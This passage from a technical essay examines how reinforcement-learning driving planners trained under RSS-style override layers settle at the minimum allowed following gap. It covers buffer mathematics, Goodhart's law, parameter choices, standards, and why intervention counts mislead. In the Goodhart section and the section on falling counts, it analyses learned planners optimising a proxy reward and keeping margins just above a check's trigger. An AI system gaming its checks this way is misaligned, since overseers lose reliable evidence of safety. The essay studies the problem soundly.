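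Some engineers reward short gaps directly. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2019) do this in *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning*, where they include a time-gap term in the reward because a road carries more traffic when cars follow closely. They note that Germany recommends a time gap of 1.8 seconds but fines drivers only below 0.9 seconds. If an override layer enforced only the lower figure, a planner whose reward always rose as the gap shrank would settle at 0.9 seconds. At 20 m/s, it would follow at 18 m instead of the recommended 36 m.

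### What keeps a planner away from the minimum

The best gap for a planner is larger than the minimum allowed if some part of the reward makes short gaps score worse before the car reaches that minimum. A comfort term can do this, because a car that follows closely has to copy the speed changes of the car ahead. Hart, Okhrin and Treiber (2021), in *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning*, trained three agents whose rewards differed only in the time gap they favoured. The agent with a 1-second gap accelerated and braked harder than the one with a 2-second gap, although both rewards gave comfort the same weight.

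A comfort cost creates a margin only if it is large enough. Suppose that each metre of gap still costs 0.1 and that discomfort costs 250/*g* per step. The total reward is

$$R(g)=-0.1\,g-\frac{250}{g}$$

which is highest at √2500, or 50 m. The planner keeps almost 10 m more than the minimum of 40.4 m, and λ is zero. If engineers reduce the discomfort cost to 100/*g*, the reward is highest at 31.6 m. The layer forbids that gap, so the planner drives at 40.4 m and λ is about 0.04.

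A reward for imitating human drivers is likewise highest at the gap the human kept. This leaves a margin if that gap was larger than the minimum, and no margin if the human drove closer.

Uncertainty can also lead a planner to keep more than the minimum gap. No planner holds a gap exactly, because the car ahead changes speed and sensors are noisy. A planner learns to leave room for this variation only if training penalizes crossing the limit, as an intervention penalty does.

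### How much buffer an intervention penalty creates

Suppose the planner aims for a gap *b* metres above the minimum, and the actual gap varies around this target in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 m. At each check, the layer intervenes if the gap is below the minimum. Each metre of buffer costs 0.1 per check, and each intervention costs *c*. The average cost per check is

$$0.1\,b+c\,\big[1-\Phi(b)\big]$$

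where Φ(*b*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than *b*. The best buffer is the point at which a little more of it would cost as much as it saves:

$$0.1=c\,\varphi(b),\qquad \varphi(b)=\frac{e^{-b^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

| Penalty *c* | Best buffer | Checks with an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or less | none | half or more |
| 0.5 | 1.2 m | 12% |
| 1 | 1.7 m | 4.8% |
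| 10 | 2.7 m | 0.3% |
| 100 | 3.5 m | 0.03% |

Below a penalty of about 0.25, the drawback of the first metre of buffer outweighs the penalties it avoids, so the planner keeps no buffer. Above that value, the buffer grows slowly. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 adds only 1.8 m, because large deviations are so rare in a normal distribution that a short buffer prevents nearly all interventions. If large deviations were more common, for example because other drivers often cut in, the same penalty could justify a longer buffer.

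The buffer also depends on how precisely the planner controls its gap. With a standard deviation of σ metres and a cost of *k* per metre of buffer, the best buffer is

$$b=\sigma\sqrt{2\ln\frac{c}{k\,\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}}$$

as long as the fraction is greater than 1. With *c* at 1 and *k* at 0.1, a planner that holds its gap to within 0.1 m keeps a buffer of only 0.27 m, compared with 1.7 m for a standard deviation of 1 m. Better control therefore brings the car closer to the limit. Very poor control can do so too. At a standard deviation of 4 m, the first metre of buffer prevents slightly less than one intervention in ten checks, which is worth less than the 0.1 it costs, so the planner keeps no buffer.

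In all these cases, the planner's buffer starts at the rule's minimum. The penalty gives the planner no reason to allow for an error in the rule itself.

### Small errors in the rule

A car that drives exactly at the minimum gap is safe if the minimum is correct, but the minimum rests on assumptions about brakes and drivers that can be wrong. Suppose the rule requires 40 m when the true safe distance is 44 m. One planner's gaps average 60 m with a standard deviation of 10 m. Another planner, trained against the rule, averages 42 m with a standard deviation of 1 m. The table shows how often each planner's gap is too short, before the layer corrects it, for several true safe distances.

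| True safe distance | Average 60 m, spread 10 m | Average 42 m, spread 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 41 m | 2.9% | 16% |
| 42 m | 3.6% | 50% |
| 44 m | 5.5% | 98% |

The two planners break the 40 m rule equally often, so counting violations would not distinguish them. If the rule is off by 4 m, the first planner's share of unsafe gaps roughly doubles, but almost all of the second planner's gaps become unsafe.

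The risk depends on how short the unsafe gaps are as well as how often they occur. When the first planner's gap is below 44 m, it is too short by 4.2 m on average, compared with 2.1 m for the second planner. An unsafe gap leads to a collision only if the car ahead brakes hard enough. If hard braking is equally likely at any moment, the second planner is about 18 times as likely as the first to have an unsafe gap when it happens, though its collisions may be less severe. With the layer active, neither planner should stay far below 40 m for long.

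### Goodhart's law

The change in what the 40 m rule indicates is an example of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people use it for control. The law is often shortened to "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

For the planner with widely spread gaps, passing the 40 m check is good evidence of safety, because about 97% of the gaps that pass are also longer than 44 m. For the planner that trained against the same rule, only about 2% are, because training has moved its gaps into the narrow range where passing the check is the weakest evidence of safety.

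A reward can fail in the same way. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues study what happens when a learner maximises a *proxy* reward that differs from the true objective. They describe each policy by a list of numbers showing how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps given less weight. With finitely many states and actions, all the possible lists form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners. Expected reward is a linear function on this solid, so its maximum always lies on the boundary.

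This geometry explains why more training can make a learner worse. If the proxy and the true reward point in roughly the same direction, early training usually improves both. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it can no longer continue in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, so it moves along the face, which still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward. An override layer removes some of the policies a car can execute, so the layer's rules form part of the solid's boundary.

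In the driving example, suppose the proxy reward subtracts 0.1 for each metre of gap. The true reward also subtracts 1 for each metre by which the gap falls short of 44 m. As training shortens the gap from 60 m to 44 m, both rewards rise from −6 to −4.4. From 44 m to 40 m, the proxy reward rises to −4, but the true reward falls to −8, which is lower than before training. The planner stops at 40 m only because the override layer prevents a smaller gap.

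Karwowski and colleagues measured how often such reversals occur in small artificial problems, including grids, decision trees and random networks of up to 512 states. They drew pairs of rewards at random and blended them to make proxies that differed from the true reward by varying amounts. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell as the learner optimised the proxy more strongly. This rate does not apply to driving, where engineers design the reward instead of drawing it at random.

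Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for stopping training early that provably avoids the drop. In the driving example, training would have to stop before the gap fell below 44 m, even though the training reward would still be rising. They cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who showed that maximising a reward that omits some relevant features can, under certain assumptions, have arbitrarily bad results. A driving reward that includes speed but not distance beyond the legal minimum omits such a feature.

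### Car-following agents at the limit

Selvaraj, Vitale and colleagues (2024) provide the clearest driving evidence in *Adaptive Autopilot*. They trained three simulated car-following agents on drone recordings of German motorway traffic. They rewarded each agent for accelerating like a particular kind of human driver and for changing its acceleration smoothly. The aggressive drivers in the recordings most often followed at a time gap of just under 1 second, the normal ones at between 1 and 1.5 seconds, and the conservative ones at just under 2 seconds. All three agents had the same constraint, a minimum time gap of 1 second.

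The aggressive agent kept a time gap of around 1 second and braked smoothly when the gap fell below the limit. An agent trained without the constraint could follow at an unsafe distance, so the constraint kept the aggressive agent from following too closely. The normal and conservative agents followed their human models and had little need for the constraint. On average, the aggressive agent's acceleration differed from the human-like value by 0.28 m/s², compared with 0.04 m/s² for the normal agent and 0.01 m/s² for the conservative one.

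The Lagrange multiplier is consistent with this. Training weighted the constraint by λ and the reward by 1 − λ, adjusting λ throughout. For the aggressive agent, λ stayed above zero to the end, so the agent could still have gained reward by breaking the limit. The reward had more weight for the other two agents. In this experiment λ is a penalty on time spent below 1 second, whereas in the derivation above it is a penalty per metre.

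These measurements show convergence to a limit, but the limit was a penalty in training, and no override layer enforced it. Selvaraj and colleagues also show only individual drives, which they describe as typical, and don't give the distribution of time gaps over all the tests, so it is unclear how tightly the aggressive agent's gaps cluster around 1 second.

The optimal controller in the BarrierNet merging experiment also drove exactly at its limit. It computed its actions from a known model instead of learning them, so its driving confirms the mathematics but is not evidence about learned planners.

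### Agents with a target inside the limits

Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor*, combined a hard override with a reward that favours the middle of the envelope. They trained a simulated adaptive cruise control to follow a car through typical city traffic. A projection layer kept the time gap between 1 and 2 seconds. At speeds above 5 m/s, the reward for a time gap *h* was

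$$R=-(h-1.5)^2$$

At the 1-second limit, this reward rises as the gap gets longer, so the agent has no incentive to stay there. After training, the agent kept a gap of close to 1.5 seconds. The layer did not cause it to drive at the limit, even though the algorithm credited each proposed action with the reward for the corrected one. The derivation predicts that the same agent and layer would settle near 1 second if the reward rose steadily as the gap shrank, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

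The layer was still needed even when the target was inside the limits. An agent that trained and drove without the layer also followed its target well, but occasionally broke the distance limits.

Hart and colleagues trained three driving agents without an override layer. The agents' rewards favoured time gaps of 1, 1.5 and 2 seconds respectively. Behind a car that replayed a real drive in Naples, each agent roughly kept its own favoured gap while moving, so the gap at which the reward peaked was enough to determine how closely the agent followed.

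Hart and colleagues also report one of the few distributions in this literature, although it covers time to collision rather than the gap. They simulated 15 drives behind lead vehicles from the Naples recordings, once with a learned agent and once with the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard car-following formula. The lowest time to collision was 1.99 seconds for the agent and 2.04 seconds for the formula. Apart from some values near 2 seconds, the agent's times were longer. Neither follower had a fixed limit, so the distribution cannot show whether a planner would drive close to one.

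Zhu and colleagues rewarded their agent for keeping time gaps common among human drivers. They fitted a log-normal curve to the time gaps in 1,341 car-following events on a Californian motorway and used the height of the curve, which peaks at about 1.3 seconds, as a reward. Further terms penalised jerk and any time to collision below 7 seconds. The trained agent kept time gaps of between 1 and 2 seconds. Its time to collision fell below 5 seconds in 8% of events, compared with 35% for the human drivers.

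A reward shaped like the log-normal distribution of human time gaps is highest at a gap shorter than the median, because the distribution's long right tail puts its peak below its median. With the values that Zhu and colleagues fitted, the median is about 1.5 seconds, and two thirds of human time gaps are longer than the one that earns the most reward. To make the agent follow like a typical driver, an engineer could place the peak at the median instead. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) also uses a log-normal reward, but bases it on a desired minimum gap that grows with speed.

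Other designs set the target distance separately from the minimum. In *Stable and Safe Reinforcement Learning via a Barrier-Lyapunov Actor-Critic Approach* (2023), a simulated car has to stay between 9 and 10 m behind the car ahead, while barrier functions enforce a separate minimum distance to the cars in front and behind. Engineers can then choose the margin directly. If they set only a minimum, the margin depends on the rest of the agent's reward.

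De Cooman and Suykens (2025), in *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options*, do something similar for a simulated three-lane motorway. Hard limits on the agent's actions keep enough distance for the car to stop safely if the one ahead brakes. The reward separately penalises a short following distance, along with the wrong speed, drifting from the lane centre and failing to keep right. None of their trained agents crashed. The margin depends on the penalties' weights. If the penalty for a wrong speed outweighs the one for a short following distance, the gap that earns the most reward can still be the hard minimum.

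### Rewards and scores with a pass mark

A score with a pass mark gives a planner no credit for extra margin. If a time to collision of 1 second earns full marks and 0.9 seconds earns none, a planner earns no more marks at 3 seconds than at 1, and it can make faster progress by staying close to 1. Engineers who tune a planner on such a score therefore reward it for driving near the threshold, even without an override layer.

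In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, the reward is the car's speed divided by its desired speed while it keeps a safe distance, and zero otherwise. A mask also removes unsafe actions. Suppose a car driving at its desired speed of 10 m/s approaches another travelling at 6 m/s and cannot change lane. It earns 1 per step at 10 m/s but only 0.6 at 6 m/s, so the best plan is to brake as late as the safe distance allows. Once it has slowed to 6 m/s, it earns 0.6 per step at any safe gap. The planner has no reason to widen the gap again, because that would mean driving more slowly for a while.

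The prediction that planners drive at the smallest margin allowed follows from the reward. The published results don't show whether it is true, because they cover collisions, speed and reward but not the gap to the car ahead. In the multi-lane tests, the car had no collisions in normal traffic, but 13.4% of test drives ended in a collision when nearby vehicles made sudden lane changes. A car that keeps no spare distance has less room to respond to a sudden lane change, but a vehicle that pulls in at close range could also hit a car that keeps a longer gap.

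None of the car-following and motorway results described here gives the distribution of a learned planner's gaps when a hard override layer's minimum is the only limit on them. Researchers could obtain it by recording the actual gap minus the required gap at every time step. They could also estimate how strongly the limit affects the planner by training it under two different minimums, for example 1 second and 1.2 seconds. If the average time gap rises by about 0.2 seconds, the limit determines how closely the planner follows. If the average hardly changes, the planner's margin comes from some other part of its reward.

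## How the safety model's assumptions become the way the car drives

RSS sets the following distance for a worst case, in which the car ahead brakes as hard as the model assumes it can. Such braking is rare, but a planner that drives at the smallest gap allowed keeps the worst-case distance at all times. The values engineers chose for an emergency then determine how closely the car follows in ordinary traffic.

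### One parameter at a time

In the earlier example, the car needed a gap of 40.4 m at 20 m/s if it took 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerated at 2 m/s² during that time and then braked at 4 m/s², while the car in front braked at 8 m/s². The table changes one of these values at a time. The last column gives the share of human gaps that are shorter than the car's, to the nearest 5%, based on the curve that Zhu and colleagues fitted to time gaps on a Californian motorway.

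| Change | Required gap | Time gap | Human gaps that are shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m | 2.0 s | 75% |
| Own braking of 6 m/s² | 22.0 m | 1.1 s | 25% |
| Response time of 1 s | 56.5 m | 2.8 s | 90% |
| No acceleration during the response time | 35.0 m | 1.8 s | 60% |
| Front car brakes at up to 6 m/s² | 32.0 m | 1.6 s | 55% |
| Front car brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 45.4 m | 2.3 s | 80% |

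With the original values, a planner at the limit follows at about the same distance as the conservative drivers in Selvaraj and colleagues' German recordings. If engineers instead assume that the car's own brakes deliver 6 m/s², the same planner with the same reward follows at 1.1 seconds, like a normal driver in those recordings.

The car's own braking has the largest effect because most of the gap covers the difference between the two cars' braking distances. An extra tenth of a second of response time adds about 3.2 m to the gap, although the car covers only 2 m in that time. The rest comes from the extra acceleration the formula allows for, since a faster car needs more room to stop.

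The time gap also grows with speed. The original values require 14.1 m (1.4 seconds) at 10 m/s and 79.1 m (2.6 seconds) at 30 m/s. The car would follow more closely in town than a person who always keeps two seconds, and less closely on the motorway.

### A balance between safety and usefulness

The companies behind RSS present this influence on driving style as intended. In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, written at Intel, Mobileye's owner at the time, Weast (2020) considers a car that must never hit the vehicle ahead. It would have to assume that every vehicle can brake like a race car, so it would keep very long gaps, slow the traffic and annoy other drivers. RSS therefore assumes only behaviour that is reasonable to expect, and its parameters set the "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness". Weast writes that what counts as a safe distance may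 differ between Germany and Italy.

Weast also acknowledges that people often follow the car ahead too closely to be sure of stopping in time. Setting the parameters to match local habits would reproduce some of that risk.

Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for a software library that implements RSS, traces the braking values of 4 and 8 m/s² to a rule of thumb from German driving schools. Modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s², and if the front car were assumed to brake that hard, the 40.4 m gap would grow to 48.7 m. Intel warns that a wide difference between the two braking values makes a car too defensive to take part in dense traffic.

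The library's suggested starting values, a response time of 1 second and an acceleration of 3.5 m/s², are more cautious than those in the worked case. At 50 km/h they require a gap of about 41 m, while the usual German rule for human drivers gives 25 m. Intel concludes that the parameters may need adjusting to allow reasonable driving.

Intel calls the values suggestions, open to discussion and regulation. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* leaves them to industry and standards bodies, probably with help from regulators. In *Vision Zero*, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that map data collected by cars could show how people drive on each road and help regulators set rules for that road.

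### Brakes, slopes and ice

No single set of values suits every road. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019), a study that Intel supported, examines which facts about the car and its surroundings the RSS formula depends on. Hot or worn brakes, a puddle or poor tyres can weaken the car's braking. In a bend, the tyres use part of their grip to turn the car, which leaves less for stopping. On a descent, gravity works against the brakes. A 5% slope reduces both cars' braking by about 0.5 m/s², which raises the required gap in the worked example from 40.4 m to about 46 m.

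The road surface can change the required gap far more. Koopman and colleagues calculate the gap for two cars at 25 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds and a front car that can brake at up to 1 g (9.8 m/s²).

| Own braking, at least | Required gap | Time gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 g | 40.5 m | 1.6 s |
| 0.3 g | 100.1 m | 4.0 s |
| 0.05 g, as on ice | 695.3 m | 27.8 s |

A car that always allowed for ice would stay almost 700 m behind the car ahead on a dry summer road, but never allowing for ice would leave it far too close in winter.

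Measuring the conditions only partly helps, because every measurement has some error. The two cars may also have different grip on the same stretch of road. The front car might brake on a cleared track while the rear car's tyres, slightly to one side, are on ice. Koopman and colleagues reject putting probability distributions into the formula as a solution, because it would give up much of the benefit of a formal proof.

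They propose instead to divide the car's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is designed to drive, into "micro-ODDs". Each covers a narrow range of conditions, such as flat, dry roads, and the car uses the worst values within that range. The safety proof then holds as long as the car has selected the right range. Indirect evidence can influence the selection, so a ball rolling into the street could switch the car to a range in which it expects a child to follow.

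The borders between braking ranges also affect how the car drives, because moving a border changes the following distance of every car whose braking ability is near it. In Koopman and colleagues' example, a car whose braking falls in the range from 0.6 to 1 g must keep a following distance of 40.5 m, while one that can brake at 1 g or more needs only 16.7 m.

Switching between ranges is hardest for a planner that drives at the limit. If the road becomes slippery and the assumed braking falls from 0.6 to 0.3 g, the planner is immediately 60 m too close, and dropping back at 5 m/s takes 12 seconds. Koopman and colleagues suggest switching early where the change is foreseeable, such as before a bridge in near-freezing weather.

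They also found a case that the original formula misses. The formula compares where the two cars stop, but the cars can touch before that if the rear car has better brakes. Suppose both travel at 20 m/s, the front car can brake at only 4 m/s², and the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² after its half-second response. The original formula requires no gap, but the rear car needs a gap of at least 1.9 m because it gains that much on the front car before becoming the slower of the two.

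### What the IEEE standard requires

The industry standard IEEE 2846-2022 covers the assumptions that a safety model makes about other road users. According to an overview by its publisher, the engineering association IEEE (2022), the standard lists common driving situations and the behaviours a model must assume limits for in each. For a car following another vehicle, the only entry is the hardest braking to expect from the vehicle ahead. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the entries include walking speed and how quickly the pedestrian can turn.

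The standard gives these limits as symbols without numerical values. An assumption must be reasonably foreseeable, which the standard defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The definition does not specify how rare an event must be before a model may ignore it. The standard also suggests ways to verify that a model uses the assumptions but sets no pass mark. IEEE's working group places perception and prediction errors outside its scope and adds that compliance does not guarantee that the whole system is safe.

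Two developers can therefore consider the same behaviour and still produce cars that drive differently. If one assumes that the front car brakes at up to 6 m/s² and the other assumes 10 m/s², their cars follow at 32.0 m and 45.4 m in the worked case. The 10 m/s² figure appears in a German regulation that IEEE cites as a precedent. The required assumptions concern other road users, so they do not include the following car's own braking and response time, which had the largest effects in the first table.

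According to IEEE, the 2022 standard is still active and has an amendment, 2846a-2025, that adds lane-change scenarios and more types of road user. A May 2026 status report listed the amendment as newly published, with a formal reissue due that summer (IEEE, 2026). IEEE (2025) describes a companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, as guidance on how to find the missing values for the assumptions, update them as a situation develops and validate the choice. It is a recommended practice, so the developer still chooses the values.

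### Bounds from recorded traffic

One way to find the values is to measure what road users do. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) applied the standard's method to almost three hours of drone recordings from a university campus in Aachen, where the speed limit is 50 km/h. The program treated each car in turn as the automated one, searched for four of the standard's scenarios and recorded how the other road users moved. The highest value in each category became the bound.

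In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the vehicle ahead never braked harder than 2.01 m/s², a fifth of the German regulation's figure. With this value for the front car and the worked case's values for the rear car, the original RSS formula requires no gap at 50 km/h. Koopman and colleagues' correction requires about 1.5 m, or a ninth of a second of travel at that speed. A planner driving at this limit would follow the car ahead almost bumper to bumper.

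The recordings are accurate but include no emergency stops. The largest value in a sample also tends to rise as the sample grows, so three years of the same traffic would give different bounds than three hours. Other categories had even less data. The bound for a pedestrian walking ahead of the car, for example, comes from three cases, which Certad and colleagues say may not be representative. They propose using the bounds in test scenarios as well as in design, and the campus values are more suitable for tests of ordinary driving.

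Recorded traffic shows everyday behaviour well, but it is a poor guide to worst cases unless the recording is long enough to contain some. Using a high percentile instead of the maximum gives a more stable figure, but the developer then has to choose the percentile.

### Reference drivers in regulation

Regulators can also compare an automated car with a model of a good human driver. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the car to avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A collision counts as preventable if a simulated skilled and attentive driver would avoid it in the same situation.

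The answer depends heavily on the model. In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) ran four models on scenes from German motorway recordings. Two come from Regulation 157. The first, Reg157, brakes at 6 m/s² after the time to collision falls below a speed-dependent threshold. The second, the "careful and competent human driver", reacts when the time to collision falls below 2 seconds and brakes at up to about 7.6 m/s². The third model follows RSS, and the fourth, the Fuzzy Safety Model, brakes early and can brake gently.

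De Gelder and Op den Camp took 482 recordings in which the vehicle ahead slowed sharply and simulated each one ten times, with starting time gaps from 2 seconds down to 0.2 seconds. They also tested scenes in which a vehicle cut in or left the lane to reveal a slower one. The table gives the number of collisions.

| Model | Vehicle ahead brakes (4,820 runs) | Vehicle cuts in (3,620 runs) | Vehicle ahead leaves lane (8,190 runs) |
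|---|---|---|---|
| Reg157 | 2,202 | 349 | 195 |
| Careful and competent driver | 1,303 | 538 | 65 |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 15 | 387 | 23 |
| RSS | 6 | 266 | 21 |

The two models from the regulation crash so often behind a braking vehicle because they brake only once the time to collision is short. At equal speeds, the time to collision is infinite however small the gap. In an extreme example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a car at 10 m/s behind one at 9.99 m/s reaches a time to collision of 2 seconds only when the gap is 2 cm. RSS and the Fuzzy Safety Model respond to the gap itself and start braking earlier. The few RSS collisions do not contradict the RSS proof, since many runs started with a gap well below the required distance.

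The choice of model affects which crashes count against a manufacturer, because a collision counts as unpreventable if the reference driver also crashes. A planner tuned to do no worse than Reg157 would have little reason to keep a long gap, but a planner tuned to match RSS would have to keep one. De Gelder and Op den Camp did not try to decide which model best represents a skilled driver, and they call for more research on that question.

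### Letting the parameters follow the conditions

A car can avoid one fixed worst case by adjusting its assumptions as it drives. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-CASE*, tested this in the CARLA simulator. Every two seconds, a vision-language model classifies the road surface, weather, time of day and lighting from the front camera. A table converts the surface into a friction value of 0.8 for dry, 0.4 for wet and 0.2 for snow, which determines how hard the safety model assumes the car can brake. Poor visibility adds a further margin to the RSS distance:

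$$\Delta=(d_0+\tau v)\,(1-o_f)^{\alpha}$$

Here *v* is the car's speed, $o_f$ is visibility on a scale from 0 to 1, and $d_0$, τ and α are constants. The margin is zero when visibility is perfect. The safety envelope also limits combined braking and steering, because both use the same tire grip.

In 54 runs in which the vehicle ahead braked hard to a stop, the car with the adaptive envelope succeeded every time, while the car whose envelope always assumed a dry road and good visibility succeeded 82% of the time. On snow, the success rates were 100% and 50%. The fixed envelope failed on snow mostly because the car assumed more grip than it had when steering and slid out of its lane. The test therefore supports adapting the friction value but provides less evidence about following distance.

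Visibility had a clearer effect on the gap. The average gap behind a vehicle at constant speed widened from 24 m on a clear day to 48 m on an unlit road at night. All the controllers completed these runs, so the results show how much the gap grew but not how many collisions the extra distance might prevent.

The adaptive envelope depends on correct classification. After training on simulator images, the model identified all four conditions correctly in 98.3% of test images, up from 42.5% before. The test images came from the same simulator, and real roads vary more. With the other values from the worked case, the required gap at 20 m/s is about 98 m on snow and 13 m on a dry road. If the model mistook snow for a dry surface, a planner at the limit would follow at 13 m.

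Yang and colleagues used a controller that computes its actions from a model of the car, and they left other controllers to future work. A learned planner that does not receive the current limit as an input will propose its dry-road gap on snow, and the override layer will have to correct it repeatedly. A network can take such an input, as in *SafeCast* (Liao, Kong and colleagues, 2025), which supplies RSS distances to a network that predicts how vehicles will move but does not plan the car's own driving.

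### Stricter or varied limits in training

Engineers can also create a margin by training the planner under a stricter safety envelope than the one in the finished car. Suppose they set the car's assumed braking to 3.5 m/s² in training and 4 m/s² on the road. At 20 m/s, the planner learns to stay 48.3 m behind the vehicle ahead, but the layer in the finished car acts only when the gap falls to 40.4 m. The difference of almost 8 m can absorb small planner errors and makes interventions rarer.

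Stricter training works only if the planner learns to keep the distance itself. A planner that keeps proposing to accelerate and relies on the layer to stop it at 48.3 m will close to 40.4 m once the layer allows it. The training therefore needs an intervention penalty, or another signal that changes the proposals. A permanent drawback is that the car follows at 2.4 seconds instead of 2.0, which gives other drivers more room to cut in.

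The BarrierNet merging experiment is the closest driving test described so far. Its networks satisfied the time-gap rule more reliably when the controller they imitated kept a margin above it, but the engineers changed only the examples, not the safety layer's rule. Könighofer and colleagues did change the layer in the snake game, but in the opposite direction. Under the strict shield, the learner trained with the lenient shield won about as often as the one trained with the strict shield.

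A third remedy is to vary the parameters during training, so that the planner cannot fit its driving to one exact limit. The result depends on whether the planner has access to the current values. Suppose it does not, and the minimum gap varies between training episodes, following a normal distribution with a mean of 40 m and a standard deviation of 5 m. The buffer formula from the previous section then applies, with the spread of the minimum in place of the spread of the planner's gap. If the penalty is 0.1 for each metre of gap and 10 for each intervention, the planner aims for about 50 m. If the intervention penalty is only 1, the penalty for extra distance outweighs the benefit of fewer interventions, and the planner keeps no buffer. With no intervention penalty, the planner can rely on the layer to set the right gap in every episode.

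If the planner receives the current values, it can learn to match its gap to them. Engineers could then change the car's following distance without retraining the network. But the planner would again drive at whatever minimum they set, with no margin for error in that minimum. Hiding the values protects against such errors, but the car then keeps a long gap on every road.

None of the driving studies described so far trained a planner with varied safety parameters, or with a stricter override layer than the one it later drove with. A useful test would be to train planners under fixed, stricter and varied limits, then compare the gaps they leave and their collisions when the true safe distance is longer than the rule assumes.

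### Who chooses the driving style

When the reward leads a planner to drive at the safety layer's limit, the people who set the safety parameters choose its following distance. In the worked case, raising the car's assumed braking from 4 to 5 m/s² shortens the gap from 40.4 m to 29.4 m. A company could make that change as a routine update to its brake model, and its cars would then follow much more closely.

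Standards and regulations only loosely restrict this choice. The IEEE working group's eight voting members are all companies: Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, Qualcomm, Nvidia, Uber, Waymo and Zoox. Regulators such as the US Department of Transportation occasionally attend as observers. Since the standard does not specify the numbers, each developer decides how much risk of a rear-end collision to accept in exchange for a shorter gap.

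To trace the decision, an investigator would need several records from the developer:

- the parameter values in each software version, for each region and road condition, with the reasons for them and the name of whoever approved them;
- the values and the reward that the developer used in training;
- the actual gap and the required gap at every time step on the road.

If the safety model determines the driving style, the gaps the car keeps will change when the developer changes one of the model's parameters, as in the earlier test with two different minimums.

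Outsiders can measure a car's gaps with a roadside camera or a drone, but they cannot reliably infer the assumptions behind them. A response time of 0.48 seconds, with braking of 3.5 m/s² for the car itself and 6.2 m/s² for the car in front, gives almost exactly the same gaps as the original values whenever both cars travel at the same speed. The gaps differ when the car approaches a slower one. For example, at 20 m/s behind a vehicle at 10 m/s, the original values require 59.1 m and the alternative ones 64.5 m. Recordings of such approaches could narrow down the values, but the reasons for choosing them appear only in the developer's files.

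## What intervention and disengagement counts show about a planner

Outsiders rarely see the gaps and parameter values in a developer's files. Instead, they have usually had counts, such as the number of times a human took over from a test car. Developers also count how often the override layer changed the planner's proposal. Whether a low count is evidence of a good planner depends on what triggered each event and why the number is low.

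### What each count includes

| Count | What triggers it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Override intervention | The layer's rules reject a proposal | Dangers that the rules do not cover or the sensors miss |
| Test-driver takeover | The driver decides to take control | Dangers that the driver does not notice or the layer has already dealt with |
| Reported disengagement | The company judges that an event meets the legal definition | Everything the override layer does while automated driving stays on |

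California's former rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode when the technology failed or when safety required the test driver to take immediate control. An override layer that brakes for a queue leaves the autonomous mode on, so it could correct the planner many times a day without producing a reportable disengagement.

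Override interventions also need a counting rule. If the layer checks ten times a second and brakes for two seconds, a log can record this as 20 changed proposals, one intervention or two seconds of override. If the layer briefly releases the brake partway through, the same event may count as two interventions. Counts from different developers are comparable only if the developers group corrections the same way.

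A takeover count mixes very different events. *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests* (Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues, 2026) reports on 26 rides along a suburban route in a van running the open-source driving software Autoware. The van covered 236 km in automated mode, and humans took over 30 times.

| Cause | Takeovers |
|---|---|
| The software lost track of an object it had detected | 8 |
| It misread a traffic light | 4 |
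| It got stuck behind vehicles parked in its lane | 6 |
| It reacted too late to a vehicle hidden behind another | 2 |
| Hardware or positioning failed | 4 |
| The driver took over unnecessarily | 6 |

Only eight of the 30 takeovers came from the planning software, and in six of those the van was stuck rather than in danger. Seegert and colleagues therefore sort takeovers into five classes: critical safety failures, precautions, traffic violations, deadlocks and false positives. An expert assigned the classes from the recordings, and the researchers acknowledge that this involves subjective judgement.

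### Why a count falls

A falling number of override interventions has at least five possible explanations, and more than one can be true at once.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| The planner is safer | With the same layer settings, it needs fewer interventions on a fixed set of scenes, and it has fewer collisions in simulation with the layer off |
| The roads are easier | The rate on each type of road is unchanged, but the car drives more on the easy ones |
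| The envelope is looser | The count rises again when the old version of the layer checks the new planner's proposals |
| The planner stops just short of the trigger | Most margins lie just above the limit, and a slightly stricter limit multiplies the count |
| The planner has become timid | The car takes longer on the same routes and waits for larger gaps at junctions |

A change in road mix alone can greatly reduce the intervention rate, even if the planner stays the same. Suppose a planner needs 10 interventions per 1,000 km in the city and 1 per 1,000 km on the motorway. If 80% of its driving is in the city, the overall rate is 8.2 per 1,000 km. If the company moves most of its testing to the motorway, so that only 20% is in the city, the rate drops to 2.8.

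To check whether the new safety envelope is looser, an engineer can run the old layer over the new car's logs. But the old layer would have braked earlier, which would have changed everything that followed, so only the first disagreement in each encounter is a fair comparison unless a simulator replays the rest.

Timid driving is easy to mistake for safe driving because it reduces collisions as well as interventions. HACO's planner, for example, learned to drive slowly and give way often. A report of intervention counts should therefore include a measure of the planner's progress.

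### Equal counts from different planners

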